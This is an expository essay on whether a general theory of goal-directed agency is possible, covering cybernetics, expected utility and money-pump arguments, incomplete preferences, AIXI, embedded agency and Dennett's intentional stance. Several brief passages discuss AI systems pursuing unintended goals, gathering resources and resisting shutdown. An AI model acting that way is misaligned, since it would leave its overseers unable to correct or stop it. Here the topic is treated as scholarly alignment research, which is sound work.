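# Whether a general theory of goal-directed intelligence is achievable, and what it would do for AI alignment

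## What a general theory of goal-directed intelligence would have to explain

Some systems behave as if they were trying to bring something about. They reach similar outcomes from many starting points, and they often find another route when one is blocked. Biologists, philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers study this capacity as agency, which *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) describes as the capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. A general theory of agency would apply to both organisms and machines. Nobody has one yet, but there are many partial theories built for different purposes. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) lists seven earlier characterisations of an agent before adding its own.

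Five examples illustrate the range. A rock rolls down a hill and stops at the bottom. A thermostat switches a heater on when the room is colder than the setting and off when it is warmer. A bacterium swims up a sugar gradient by alternating straight runs with tumbles that point it in a random new direction. It tumbles less often while the sugar around it is getting stronger, so on balance it drifts towards the source. A mouse finds its way through a maze to a piece of cheese. A language-model agent, which is a language model that operates a computer by issuing commands and reading the output, carries out a task that somebody has typed in. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) pairs the mouse with such an agent, whose task is to block access on a server to "sudo", the command that gives a user an administrator's powers.

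Most people would call the mouse an agent but not the rock, and would be unsure about some cases in between. It is hard to say why. The rock also reaches the same end every time, so that can't be the criterion. Some goal fits any behaviour, so finding one that fits doesn't settle the matter either. Abel and colleagues point out that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° perfectly fits the goal "set the temperature to 20°", and that an observer can credit a rock with the goal of rolling downhill, or even of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A theory has to separate these empty descriptions from the informative ones.

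### Purpose as feedback

The best-known early attempt grew out of weapons research. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict from tracking data where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the project failed but led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between the present state of affairs and an intended one. Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth then wrote a short essay that became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

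*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) examines an object's inputs and outputs and deliberately leaves aside its inner construction. It calls behaviour active if the object itself supplies the energy and passive if it does not, as with a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to some final condition. A clock's behaviour is orderly but not purposeful, because its movement does not tend towards any final condition, whereas the behaviour of a target-seeking torpedo is purposeful. The torpedo works by negative feedback, in which its remaining error, the gap between its position and the target's, controls what it does next. A thermostat does the same with temperature.

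They then graded feedback by how much prediction it involves. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to without predicting anything, and the bacterium would belong in the same grade. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is about to be, which takes one prediction. A person throwing a stone at a moving target has to predict two paths, the target's and the stone's.

Rosenblueth and colleagues used their account to explain failures of purposeful behavior as well as to classify it. If a machine that chases a moving light overshoots badly, it then overcorrects, and the swings grow until it misses altogether. They saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. Such a patient looks normal at rest, but when he lifts a glass of water, his hand swings more and more widely as it nears his mouth, and the water spills. They proposed that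 the cerebellum's main job is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. Their analysis covered both the machine and the patient, which is roughly what a general theory should do.

It had gaps. The three men conceded one, that "may be interpreted" is a vague phrase to rest a definition on. Another is that they class a snake's strike at a frog as purposeful even though it is too fast for any correction on the way, so purpose cannot consist in correction during the act. The philosopher Richard Taylor pointed out in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950) that, on the essay's definition of behaviour, a perfectly still object exhibits behaviour whenever things move around it. He also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without quietly bringing in a human purpose. This doubt has some force for the thermostat, because its error is an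 error only relative to a setting that a person chose. Nobody chose a setting for the bacterium, which is one reason biologists have wanted their own definitions of agency.

### Agents, policies and models of the world

Later theories take most of their vocabulary from decision theory and from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act by collecting rewards. In the broadest use, an agent is a system that someone describes as choosing actions, based on what it senses, to bring about some outcome. Everything outside the agent is its environment. At each step the agent receives an observation and takes an action, and the record of both so far is its history. A policy is the rule that gives the agent's action for each history. A random policy gives a probability for each action, which Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*,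 writes as π(a | h, g), the probability of action *a* given history *h* and task *g*. The thermostat's policy fits on one line, while a language-model agent's policy takes in the instruction and the transcript so far and gives probabilities for the next command.

Predicting what a policy leads to requires a model of the environment. The usual choice is a Markov decision process, or MDP, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities of the states that may follow each state and action, generally with a numerical reward. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything relevant to what happens next. The agent sees the whole state in an MDP, but only part of it in a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. The standard illustration is a maze. As Murphy (2024) explains in *Reinforcement Learning*, a view of a door may match many places that each call for a different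 move, so the agent has to use what it remembers. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, describe a mouse that knows neither its own position nor the cheese's and can only smell which direction the cheese lies in. The language-model agent similarly sees only the output of the commands it has run, not the whole server.

A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent is said to prefer. In an MDP, the utility is usually the total reward. Because outcomes are uncertain, theories mostly work with expected utility, the average over possible outcomes weighted by probability. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a mouse that stands in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with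 probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1, and getting it is worth 1. The expected utility of choosing right is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and that of choosing left is 0.30, so a mouse that maximises expected utility goes right. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse learns of this, it should switch.

That last step requires the mouse to have some grasp of what its moves lead to. A world model is information that can be used to predict how the environment will change after each action. People use the term more loosely than this, and Zhu complains that they apply it to learned simulators, video generators, and models that predict observations and actions together. A policy can contain the same information implicitly, so a world model need not be a separate component. Some recent work uses mathematical proof to examine whether a policy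 must contain this information.

### Intended goals and pursued goals

People use "the system's goal" to mean either the outcome a designer intended or the outcome the system's own behaviour tracks. The difference is clear in simple artefacts. A gun has a use, but as Rosenblueth and colleagues noted, attaining a goal is not part of how it works.

With systems that learn, the difference can stay hidden. Suppose someone trains a mouse in a maze where the cheese is always on the right. The mouse may learn to go to the cheese, or it may learn to go right. Either way it moves identically on every training run, so the trainer, who wanted it to seek the cheese, can't tell by watching which it has learned. Moving the cheese to the left would reveal the answer. For the language-model agent, the two goals might be "block sudo access" and "produce a report that the user will accept". These lead to the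 same behavior as long as the user checks carefully.

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and its researchers want a theory of agency mainly because a system might pursue something else. Many arguments about catastrophic risk start from a capable system that is pursuing a goal nobody intended. They then claim that the system would also pursue instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources and staying in operation, because these help to achieve almost any final goal. Kenton and colleagues cite this worry as a motive for a formal theory, along with the concern that goal-directed behaviour can go wrong in conditions its designers didn't anticipate. But a given system may not pursue goals, or may do so only in a weak sense. The essay *agency is not a natural kind* argues that agency is a useful summary of how people decide and act, but may mislead when applied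 to AI. MacDermott and colleagues report that some prominent researchers have called for AI systems that are not agents, and nobody can follow that advice without some way of telling which systems those are.

### Four things a theory could deliver

"A general theory" covers several ambitions that need not succeed or fail together:

1. a test of which systems are agents;
2. a measure of how strongly a system pursues a given goal;
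3. theorems about what must be inside a system that pursues goals successfully;
4. predictions of how a system will behave in new conditions.

Researchers still disagree about how to classify the thermostat, the simplest device on the list. Under the test Rosenblueth and colleagues proposed in 1943, a working thermostat behaves purposefully because the difference between the room temperature and the setpoint controls its output. Kenton and colleagues propose a different test: a system is an agent if it would change its policy once its actions began to have different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails because it would not adapt to a wider pipe. A thermostat also fails, because if the heater were rewired to cool the room, the thermostat would keep switching it as before. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so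 on this definition the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) also denies that the thermostat is an agent, because it only compares the temperature with a setpoint and does not weigh what the difference signifies. Abel and colleagues think that no verdict is possible until an observer has fixed what counts as the system, as a goal and as adaptation. That this disagreement persists after eighty years is not encouraging for a yes-or-no test, though it may be partly about which distinction people want the word "agent" to mark.

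Measuring goal-directedness, the degree to which pursuit of a goal explains a system's behaviour, avoids the need for a sharp line between systems that have goals and systems that don't. MacDermott and colleagues score a system by how much better one can predict its behaviour by assuming that it optimises a given utility function than by guessing at random. They take the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. A mouse that wanders at random scores zero, and one that always makes the uniquely best move gets the highest score. Even this simple example raises two difficulties. First, goal-directedness is supposed to be distinct from capability, but a mouse that reaches the cheese four times in five may want it only weakly or may have a poor sense of smell. Second, someone has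 to specify the goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* asks whether wanting cheese tomorrow is still wanting cheese, and what to make of a mouse that wants cheese and olives together but not cheese alone.

Theorems about a system's internals have been more successful. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that does well enough on a sufficiently diverse set of simple goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, and that this model can be extracted from the agent's policy. The original proof assumed that the agent sees the whole state; *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of it. These results hold whatever the agent is made of, but they take its goals as given, so they don't identify which goal a system has.

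Alignment researchers most need to predict how a system will behave in new conditions, and they cannot do this from its past behaviour alone. If the cheese has always been on the right, a mouse that goes right and a mouse that goes to the cheese have identical records. The problem is quite general. Abel and colleagues repeat a point from the literature on inferring rewards from behaviour, that a reward function that is zero everywhere is consistent with anything a system does, because an agent that gains nothing from any action has no reason to prefer one over another. Prediction therefore requires something beyond the record, such as an assumption that simpler goals are likelier, an experiment that moves the cheese, or knowledge of the mechanism. Rosenblueth and colleagues could foresee the growing swings of their light-chasing machine because they knew how its feedback worked. Such knowledge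 is much harder to get for a large neural network.

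## Ideal agents: consistent preferences and universal intelligence

Someone who doesn't know how a system works can still determine what an ideal agent would do, and then assume that a very capable system comes close to that ideal. Researchers have described two such ideals in detail. One is an expected-utility maximiser, which has perfectly consistent preferences. The other is AIXI, the ideal agent in the theory of universal intelligence, which collects as much reward as possible across every environment that a computer could simulate.

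### Where utilities come from

The mouse on the icy floor chose by expected utility, but somebody had to tell it that cheese was worth 1. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to get such numbers out of an agent's preferences. They considered preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and assumed four axioms:

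- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers some chance of X to the same chance of Y when the remaining probability goes to the same third lottery Z.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and some other gamble between them is worse. So no outcome is infinitely good or bad.

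They proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function represents them, meaning that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. The construction assigns the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst 0. The utility of any other outcome is the probability of getting the best outcome in a gamble between best and worst that the agent likes exactly as much. If a mouse is indifferent between an olive for certain and a 60% chance of cheese with nothing otherwise, the olive has utility 0.6. The mouse therefore prefers a 55% chance of cheese, with expected utility 0.55, to a 90% chance of an olive, with expected utility 0.54. Multiplying all the utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them all, changes none of its choices. The numbers summarise the mouse's preferences and needn't correspond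 to anything in its head.

### Money pumps

The usual argument that a real agent would satisfy the axioms is that it will lose things if it doesn't. Suppose an agent prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, each strongly enough to pay a cent for the swap. It starts with A and a dollar. A trader sells it B for A and a cent, then C for B and a cent, then A for C and a cent. The agent now has A again, but only 97 cents. After 99 swaps it has A and one cent. No utility function fits its preferences, because B would need a higher number than A, C a higher number than B, and A a higher number than C.

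This agent has followed a dominated strategy, because refusing every trade would have left it better off in something it cares about and worse off in nothing. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) extends the point from rankings to quantities. Alice starts with eight apples and an orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples, and ends up with five apples and an orange. She bought oranges at four apples each and sold them for two and three. Yudkowsky argues that if no fixed exchange rate could explain Alice's trades, she could have rearranged them to end up with more fruit.

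The same reasoning applies to things people hate to put a price on. Suppose a hospital administrator wants only to save as many lives as possible. If he buys a liver transplant that saves one life for $1,000,000 and turns down a dialysis machine that saves three for $100,000, he could have saved more lives with less money. If his choices leave no room for such an improvement, he will act as if he put a consistent price on a life, apart from complications with options too large for his budget.

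AI researchers used this to predict that sufficiently advanced AI systems will behave like expected-utility maximisers. They argue that agents that don't maximise expected utility are liable to follow dominated strategies, and that sufficiently advanced systems won't follow such strategies. Yudkowsky thinks perfect coherence would take too much computation for any machine to achieve. But he argues that people won't be able to spot the lapses of a machine much more capable than they are, so they may as well predict its behaviour as if it had none. Many who accept this argument conclude from it that the machine would pursue instrumental goals such as gathering resources and resisting shutdown.

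### Every behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that the conclusion is empty. Take any policy π that gives a definite action for each history, and define a utility function over histories and actions:

U(h, a) = 1 if a = π(h), and 0 otherwise.

The policy scores 1 at every step and no policy can do better, so it maximises U. Unlike a reward that is zero everywhere, U makes this policy the only optimal one, whatever that policy is. By this standard, a robot that only twitches in a fixed pattern is a perfect utility maximiser, though it gathers no resources and doesn't guard its off switch. Even the agent that spent 99 cents trading in a circle made no mistake if it valued the sequence of swaps. Its trades were a mistake only if we assume that it cares about having A, B or C and about having money.

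In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez accepts Shah's logic but thinks Shah has missed a connection. A system will seem goal-directed if it is useful to model it as a utility maximiser. Shah's utility function isn't useful in this way, because one has to know the whole policy before writing the function down.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives a different reply: coherence depends on the preferences an agent actually has, not the ones an observer could invent to excuse its behavior. An agent that wants money but keeps paying for trades that return it to where it started has a reason to change, and the change will affect what it does. She concludes only that there is some pressure toward goal-directed behavior, which seems right for an agent that already cares somewhat about outcomes.

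Training might supply that starting point. Reinforcement learning usually grades a system on results, so it should weed out both the habit of spending resources to go in circles and any odd preference for doing so. This is a good reason to expect goal-directed behaviour from systems trained on long tasks, but it is a claim about how people train AI and does not follow from the four axioms. Shah himself thought people were likely to build goal-directed systems, but he denied that the mathematics alone shows they must.

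### Must preferences be complete?

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, attacks an earlier step. He denies that any theorem shows that agents who can't be represented as maximising expected utility are liable to follow dominated strategies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects axioms to a utility function, and Leonard Savage's also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences. Neither theorem concerns losses. Dutch book arguments describe sets of bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

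Some readers found the title perverse. One compared it to claiming that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because real elections may not meet their assumptions. The more interesting disagreement is about completeness.

Completeness is a substantive assumption, because an agent forced to choose between two options may neither prefer one nor be indifferent between them. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gains an extra dollar, but someone torn between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may be just as torn when the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls the second case a preferential gap, which completeness rules out. Mandler (2025), in *Incomplete Preferences, Global and Local*, explains that gaps can arise when a person regards several utility functions as reasonable and those functions rank the options differently. The psychologists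 Sher and McKenzie (2022), in *Incomplete preferences and rational framing effects*, also question whether rational preferences have to be complete.

A gap does seem to make an agent vulnerable to a money pump. Let A be the egg with a dollar, A-minus the egg alone, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A-minus but has no preference between B and either of them. It starts with A. A trader offers B in exchange, and the agent may as well accept. The trader then offers A-minus for B, and again the agent may as well accept. It ends up with A-minus, a dollar worse off than if it had kept A.

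However, nothing forced the agent to make the second swap. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. Because it has turned down A, it refuses A-minus and keeps the album, which it doesn't consider worse than A. If it had never held A, it could have chosen freely between the album and the egg.

He proves that this rule never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can reason backwards from them. Suppose the agent has given up A and now faces a choice between Y and Z. It would not have given up A if both were worse than A, so at least one of them, say Y, is not. The rule forbids Z only if Z is worse than A. If the agent also preferred Z to Y, then by transitivity it would prefer A to Y, which contradicts the assumption that Y is not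 worse than A.

A reader found a flaw in the rule as first stated. The agent might turn down X for a better-looking gamble, lose the gamble, and then be offered something slightly worse than X but better than what it has left. It should accept, but the rule forbids it. Thornley agreed, and restricted the rule to cases where the agent has not learned the outcome of an uncertain event in the meantime.

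The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who published a book of money-pump arguments in 2022, holds that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options the agent can still reach, not on the past. On that view, taking A-minus over B can't be irrational. Since the two swaps together are irrational, the mistake must be the first one, trading A for B. He derives from this a general requirement to keep A in such cases, and uses it to build a pump that the agent's own preferences force it to go through. Thornley answers that the AI argument needs a different premise, about how advanced systems will behave. A system that can remember what it turned down has every reason to use that memory, since doing so protects it without requiring it to give up anything it prefers. One reader pointed out that memory has its own drawbacks.

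Other defenders reply that such an agent will end up looking as if its preferences were complete. Once it has traded A for B, it will refuse anything worse than A, and later choices will restrict it further. Thornley accepts that a wide enough variety of past choices would have this effect, but adds that it might take a very long time or never happen.

The most developed defence of completeness is an argument about bargaining. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, imagine John and David sharing a pizza, where each can veto any change of topping. John ranks pepperoni above mushroom above anchovy, while David ranks anchovy above pepperoni above mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. John vetoes any switch to anchovy, and David vetoes any switch away from it, so as a pair they have no preference between anchovy and either of the other toppings.

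John and David can do better with a contract. John agrees to let mushroom be replaced with anchovy, and David agrees to let anchovy be replaced with pepperoni. Suppose that over a year the first swap is offered 20 times and the second 40 times. If David allows his swap only half the time, decided by a coin toss, then on average they will eat anchovy as often as before, mushroom 20 times less and pepperoni 20 times more. Both gain, and the pair now acts more often as if it ranked pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with gaps of this kind in its preferences has a reason to fill them, by precommitment or by modifying itself, even if nobody could have exploited it.

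They present the argument as a sketch and list its weak points. John and David ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign a contract, and they must agree about which offers are likely to come. I think the main weakness is a further one that would be hard to fix. The agent in the model misses gains because it refuses every trade across a gap in its preferences, while Thornley's agent may accept such trades.

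Such an agent can't be tricked into a sure loss, but whether it would still gain from a contract is disputed. The argument is therefore a reason to expect some gaps in preferences to close, chiefly in systems that resemble a committee with vetoes. It doesn't restore the general claim that avoiding dominated strategies requires a utility function. The question matters in practice because Thornley has proposed building AI systems with deliberate preference gaps so that they won't resist shutdown, and researchers have begun to measure how consistent language models' preferences are.

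### Universal intelligence

Expected utility theory doesn't rank agents by ability. Two agents may have equally consistent preferences, and one may be far better at getting what it prefers. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of this ability in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They took intelligence to be the ability to achieve goals in many different environments, and wrote it as a sum over environments:

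Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

- Υ(π), or upsilon, is the intelligence of the policy π.
- μ is an environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer program could simulate, chance events included, in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the policy can expect to collect in μ.
- K(μ) is the complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.

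The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about one millionth. This weighting is a form of Occam's razor, and it keeps the infinite sum finite. It can also favour specialists. If only two environments existed, with complexities of 2 and 4 bits, a policy that earned 0.5 in both would score 0.5 × 1/4 + 0.5 × 1/16, or about 0.16. A policy that earned 1 in the simpler one and nothing in the other would score 0.25.

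AIXI, which Hutter had introduced in 2000, is the agent that maximises this kind of score. At each step it considers every program that could be producing its observations and rewards. It discards the programs that don't reproduce its history and weights each remaining one by 2 to the power of minus the program's length. It then finds the plan with the highest expected total reward, allowing for what it will learn on the way. It takes the first action of that plan and starts again with the new observation.

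Suppose AIXI is in the place of the mouse that has found cheese on the right in a hundred runs. One program that fits this record always puts the cheese on the right, and another moves it to the left after run 100. If the second program is three bits longer, it gets an eighth of the first one's weight. Considering only these two, AIXI expects cheese on the right with probability 8/9, so it goes right. If it finds nothing there, it discards the first program and goes left next time. Unlike a mouse that has merely learned to go right, AIXI has reward as its goal by definition, so only its beliefs about where to find reward have to change.

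### What the measure depends on

No computer can run AIXI or calculate Υ exactly. Finding the shortest program for an environment requires knowing which shorter candidates would eventually produce the right output, and no general procedure can tell whether a running program will ever finish. Approximations are possible, however, and Joel Veness and colleagues built one in 2011 that learned a small cheese maze, tic-tac-toe and a simplified Pac-Man from experience alone. An unreachable ideal can also be a useful standard, as a frictionless surface is in physics, if it is clear what the ideal requires.

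Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that AIXI's performance can depend on the machine used to measure program length. A program's length depends on the machine that runs it, much as a sentence's length depends on the language. Switching machines changes the length of the shortest program for any given data by at most a fixed number of bits. A poor choice of machine does limited harm to a system that only predicts, because enough data will correct a poor starting point. AIXI also acts, and its actions affect what data it gets, so it may never collect the data it needs to make that correction.

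Leike and Hutter exploited this by choosing a machine on which very short programs simulate worlds where any departure from a certain policy leads to zero reward forever. AIXI then follows that policy as long as it expects more than some tiny amount of reward from it. A mouse with such beliefs would live on crumbs in one corner of the maze and never discover the cheese, because it could learn that leaving is safe only by leaving. The construction works for any computable policy, so a suitable machine can bring any such policy's intelligence score close to the maximum, while an AIXI built on one machine can score close to the minimum on another. Ideally, the measure would require a natural machine with no such traps built in, but there is no agreed definition of "natural" here. This dependence on the choice of machine is a more serious problem than uncomputability, because it affects the ranking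 that the measure was supposed to provide.

The measure also credits an agent only for collecting reward. Rewards can encode very different tasks, so Legg and Hutter could reply that a sum over environments is also a sum over goals, but the agent still has to adopt each goal as its own. A highly capable system that cared only about making paperclips would score badly wherever something else was rewarded, and its low score would reflect its goals rather than its ability. One could instead score agents on acquiring resources that help with almost any goal, such as energy, but then an impatient agent would score badly even if it was very good at getting what it wanted today. Neither version cleanly separates ability from goals, which a measure of goal-directedness also has to do.

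### Agents inside their worlds

AIXI interacts with its environment only by sending actions and receiving observations and rewards. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant compare this to a person playing a video game, who can see the whole game as something separate and can't be hurt by anything in it. Real agents are part of the world they act on. For example, a language-model agent with administrator privileges may be able to shut down the server it runs on. AIXI cannot represent such an event as the end of its own reasoning, because none of the environments it considers include that reasoning. It also cannot consider an environment that contains an exact copy of itself, because it considers only computable environments and AIXI is not computable.

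Demski and Garrabrant divide the difficulty into four problems, one of which is how an agent makes choices. An agent outside the world can compare what would happen under each action, but an agent that knows its own program may be able to work out which action it will take, and then it is unclear what "if I did otherwise" means. Suppose a program must take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and decides by looking for proofs about what it will get in each case. It might first find a proof that taking the $5 yields $5 and taking the $10 yields nothing, and so take the $5. This is the wrong choice, but the reasoning contains no error, because the program does not take the $10 and in logic any "if" statement with a false first half is true.

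An embedded agent is also smaller than its world, so it can't hold a complete model of it, least of all one that includes the agent and its model. The agent may also want to improve itself or build a successor, and must then decide whether to trust something that reasons better than it does. Finally, the agent consists of parts, and a part that is good at pursuing goals might pursue the wrong one. Wentworth and Lorell's bargaining argument already involves embedded agency, since an agent that rewrites its own preferences must be part of the world.

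In 2016, Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein made some progress on self-reference by describing a class of environments large enough to include agents that reason about that same class. This lets several ideal agents model one another as equals. The construction uses a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the oracle, and answers randomly where a definite answer would produce a contradiction. The resulting agents still need far more computation than any physical machine could supply, and they interact with their environment only through a fixed channel that does not affect their internal workings.

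## Treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals

Theories of ideal agents describe what an agent would do given a goal, but someone studying a real system usually has to infer its goal, if it has one, from what it does. Daniel Dennett proposed attributing beliefs and desires to the system and seeing how well that predicts its behaviour.

### The intentional stance

There are three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. The physical stance is to calculate it from the laws of physics and the state of the circuits. The design stance is to read the program and assume that it will run as written. The intentional stance is to ignore the circuits and the program, suppose that the computer wants to win and knows the rules and the position, and look for the best move. For a strong program, the intentional stance is usually the only practical method.

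In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett imagines a prediction contest between a person and a Martian who can calculate the path of every particle but has no notion of beliefs or desires. They watch a woman learn by phone that her husband will be home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to bring some wine. The person predicts that a car will soon pull up and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian can predict this only through an immense calculation, and the person's success seems like a miracle to it. If the husband had taken another road or gone to another shop, the Martian would have had to calculate very different events, but the person's prediction would still have come true. Dennett concludes that describing people in terms of beliefs and desires captures patterns in human affairs that hold across a great deal of physical variation.

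This leaves open what a belief is. According to what Dennett calls realism, having a certain belief is like having a certain virus, an internal fact that observers can only guess at. According to what he calls interpretationism, it is more like having style or talent. His own position draws on both. In *Real Patterns* he compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which are indispensable in calculations although nobody will ever find one by taking an object apart. He counts a pattern as real if it allows a shorter description of the data than a list of every item.

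Interpretationism needs some limit, or a falling stone would want to reach the ground. As *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains, interpretationists like Dennett credit a system with beliefs and desires only if doing so explains its behaviour better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact. This test depends heavily on what "better" means, and several researchers have tried to define it mathematically.

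### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two kinds of explanation for a record of inputs and outputs. A device explanation is a rule that gives the outputs directly. An agent explanation names a goal and derives the outputs by working out what would achieve it. The device explanation is better for the stone, because Newton's laws give the curve of its fall and "it wants to reach the ground" does not. The thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The go program AlphaGo contains a network that plays well without searching ahead. A mechanical description of this network is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while its goal, winning at go, takes a few words to state.

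To turn this into a calculation, they average over many candidates of each kind. M_d is the probability of the recorded outputs averaged over all the devices under consideration, and M_g is the same average over goals. If "agent" and "device" start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Suppose a system can move in four directions and has four possible goals. It makes ten moves, each the single best move for the same goal. That goal has a prior weight of 1/4. The method allows for agents that choose a wrong move with unknown probability ε, so ten best moves in a row have probability (1 − ε)^10. Averaged over all values of ε from 0 to 1, this is 1/11. M_g is therefore about 1/4 × 1/11 = 1/44, or 0.023, if the moves do little for the other three goals.

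A device reacts to its context, meaning what is in front of it and its last move. In each context it has some unknown probability of making each of the four moves. If all ten moves are the same and occur in the same context, the first has probability 1/4, the second 2/5, the third 3/6 and so on to 10/13, because each repetition makes the next more expected. The product, M_d, is 1/286, or 0.0035, so the probability that the system is an agent is about 0.87. If every move occurs in a different context, no move helps to predict another, so M_d is (1/4)^10, about one in a million, and the system is almost certainly an agent. The agent explanation is most favored when one goal accounts for many moves that would otherwise be separate coincidences.

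The 0.87 probability of "agent" is partly due to how the method describes devices. If each device instead had one preferred move per context and a single unknown error rate, as the agents do, ten identical moves in one context would have probability 1/44 under both explanations. The probability of "agent" would then fall to one half, which seems fairer for something that has only moved in a straight line.

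Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle in a small grid world with walls and four coloured balloons as its possible goals. They chose the triangle's moves themselves, so the results describe its path, not anything inside it. The scores below are negative natural logarithms of M_d and M_g, so lower is better, and a gap of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score | Verdict |
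|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Headed for one balloon, then went to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device (probability 0.92) |

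Most of these verdicts match common sense. The winding route to the blue balloon still counts as an agent's, because simple reactions would be unlikely to reach the balloon at all. But several results depend on what the method includes. The triangle that switched goals counts as an agent only because the method allowed for changes of goal. Otherwise its agent score would have been 92.14, and the method would have classed it as a device. Orseau and colleagues admit that "it wants to avoid walls" is a tempting description of the wall-follower, but the agent explanation could not use it because the list of possible goals included only balloons. For the random walk, giving each move a probability of 1/4 would have scored 138.6, better than either explanation, but the method has to choose one of the two.

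### Too many interpretations

Orseau and colleagues listed the goals in advance and assumed that an agent would know the map. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) do neither in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They look for every combination of goals and beliefs for which a system's behaviour would be optimal. They assume that the observer knows the system's whole policy, not just one record of its behaviour.

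They represent each combination of beliefs and goals as a teleo-environment (from the Greek *telos*, an end or purpose), an imaginary world that receives the system's actions and returns sensor readings. At each step it may also produce a success signal, which the system cannot see. A policy is optimal for a teleo-environment if no other policy has a higher probability of producing at least one success. If a system's policy is optimal, the observer may credit the system with believing that it is in that world and wanting success there. The imaginary world need not resemble the real one, since a system can have false beliefs.

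A mouse that always turns right is behaving optimally if it believes there is cheese on the right and wants to eat it, but also if it believes there is a cat on the left and wants to get away. Different combinations of beliefs and goals can therefore produce the same behaviour. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes how people can often assume that a dog wants food and infer from its actions whether it believes that some is unattended. The paper adds that people are frequently unsure of both the goals and the beliefs of an AI system, so its actions tell them much less about either.

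Every policy is optimal for some teleo-environment. In a world where success never happens, for example, all policies do equally badly, so all of them are optimal, including a random one. An interpretation that fits every policy is uninformative, so one might require a world for which the system's policy is the only optimal one. In the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), McGregor and colleagues prove that such a world exists for a policy if and only if the policy is deterministic, meaning that it never chooses at random.

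McGregor and colleagues construct a world for a given deterministic policy. Each step has a 3/4 chance of producing a success, up to and including the step where the system first departs from the policy. After that, success is impossible. A system that never departs is certain to succeed eventually. One that follows the policy for two moves and departs on the third has only three chances, so it fails with probability (1/4)^3, or 1/64. This resembles the utility function with which Rohin Shah made any behaviour optimal, except that here the policy is built into the system's supposed beliefs about the world instead of its utility function.

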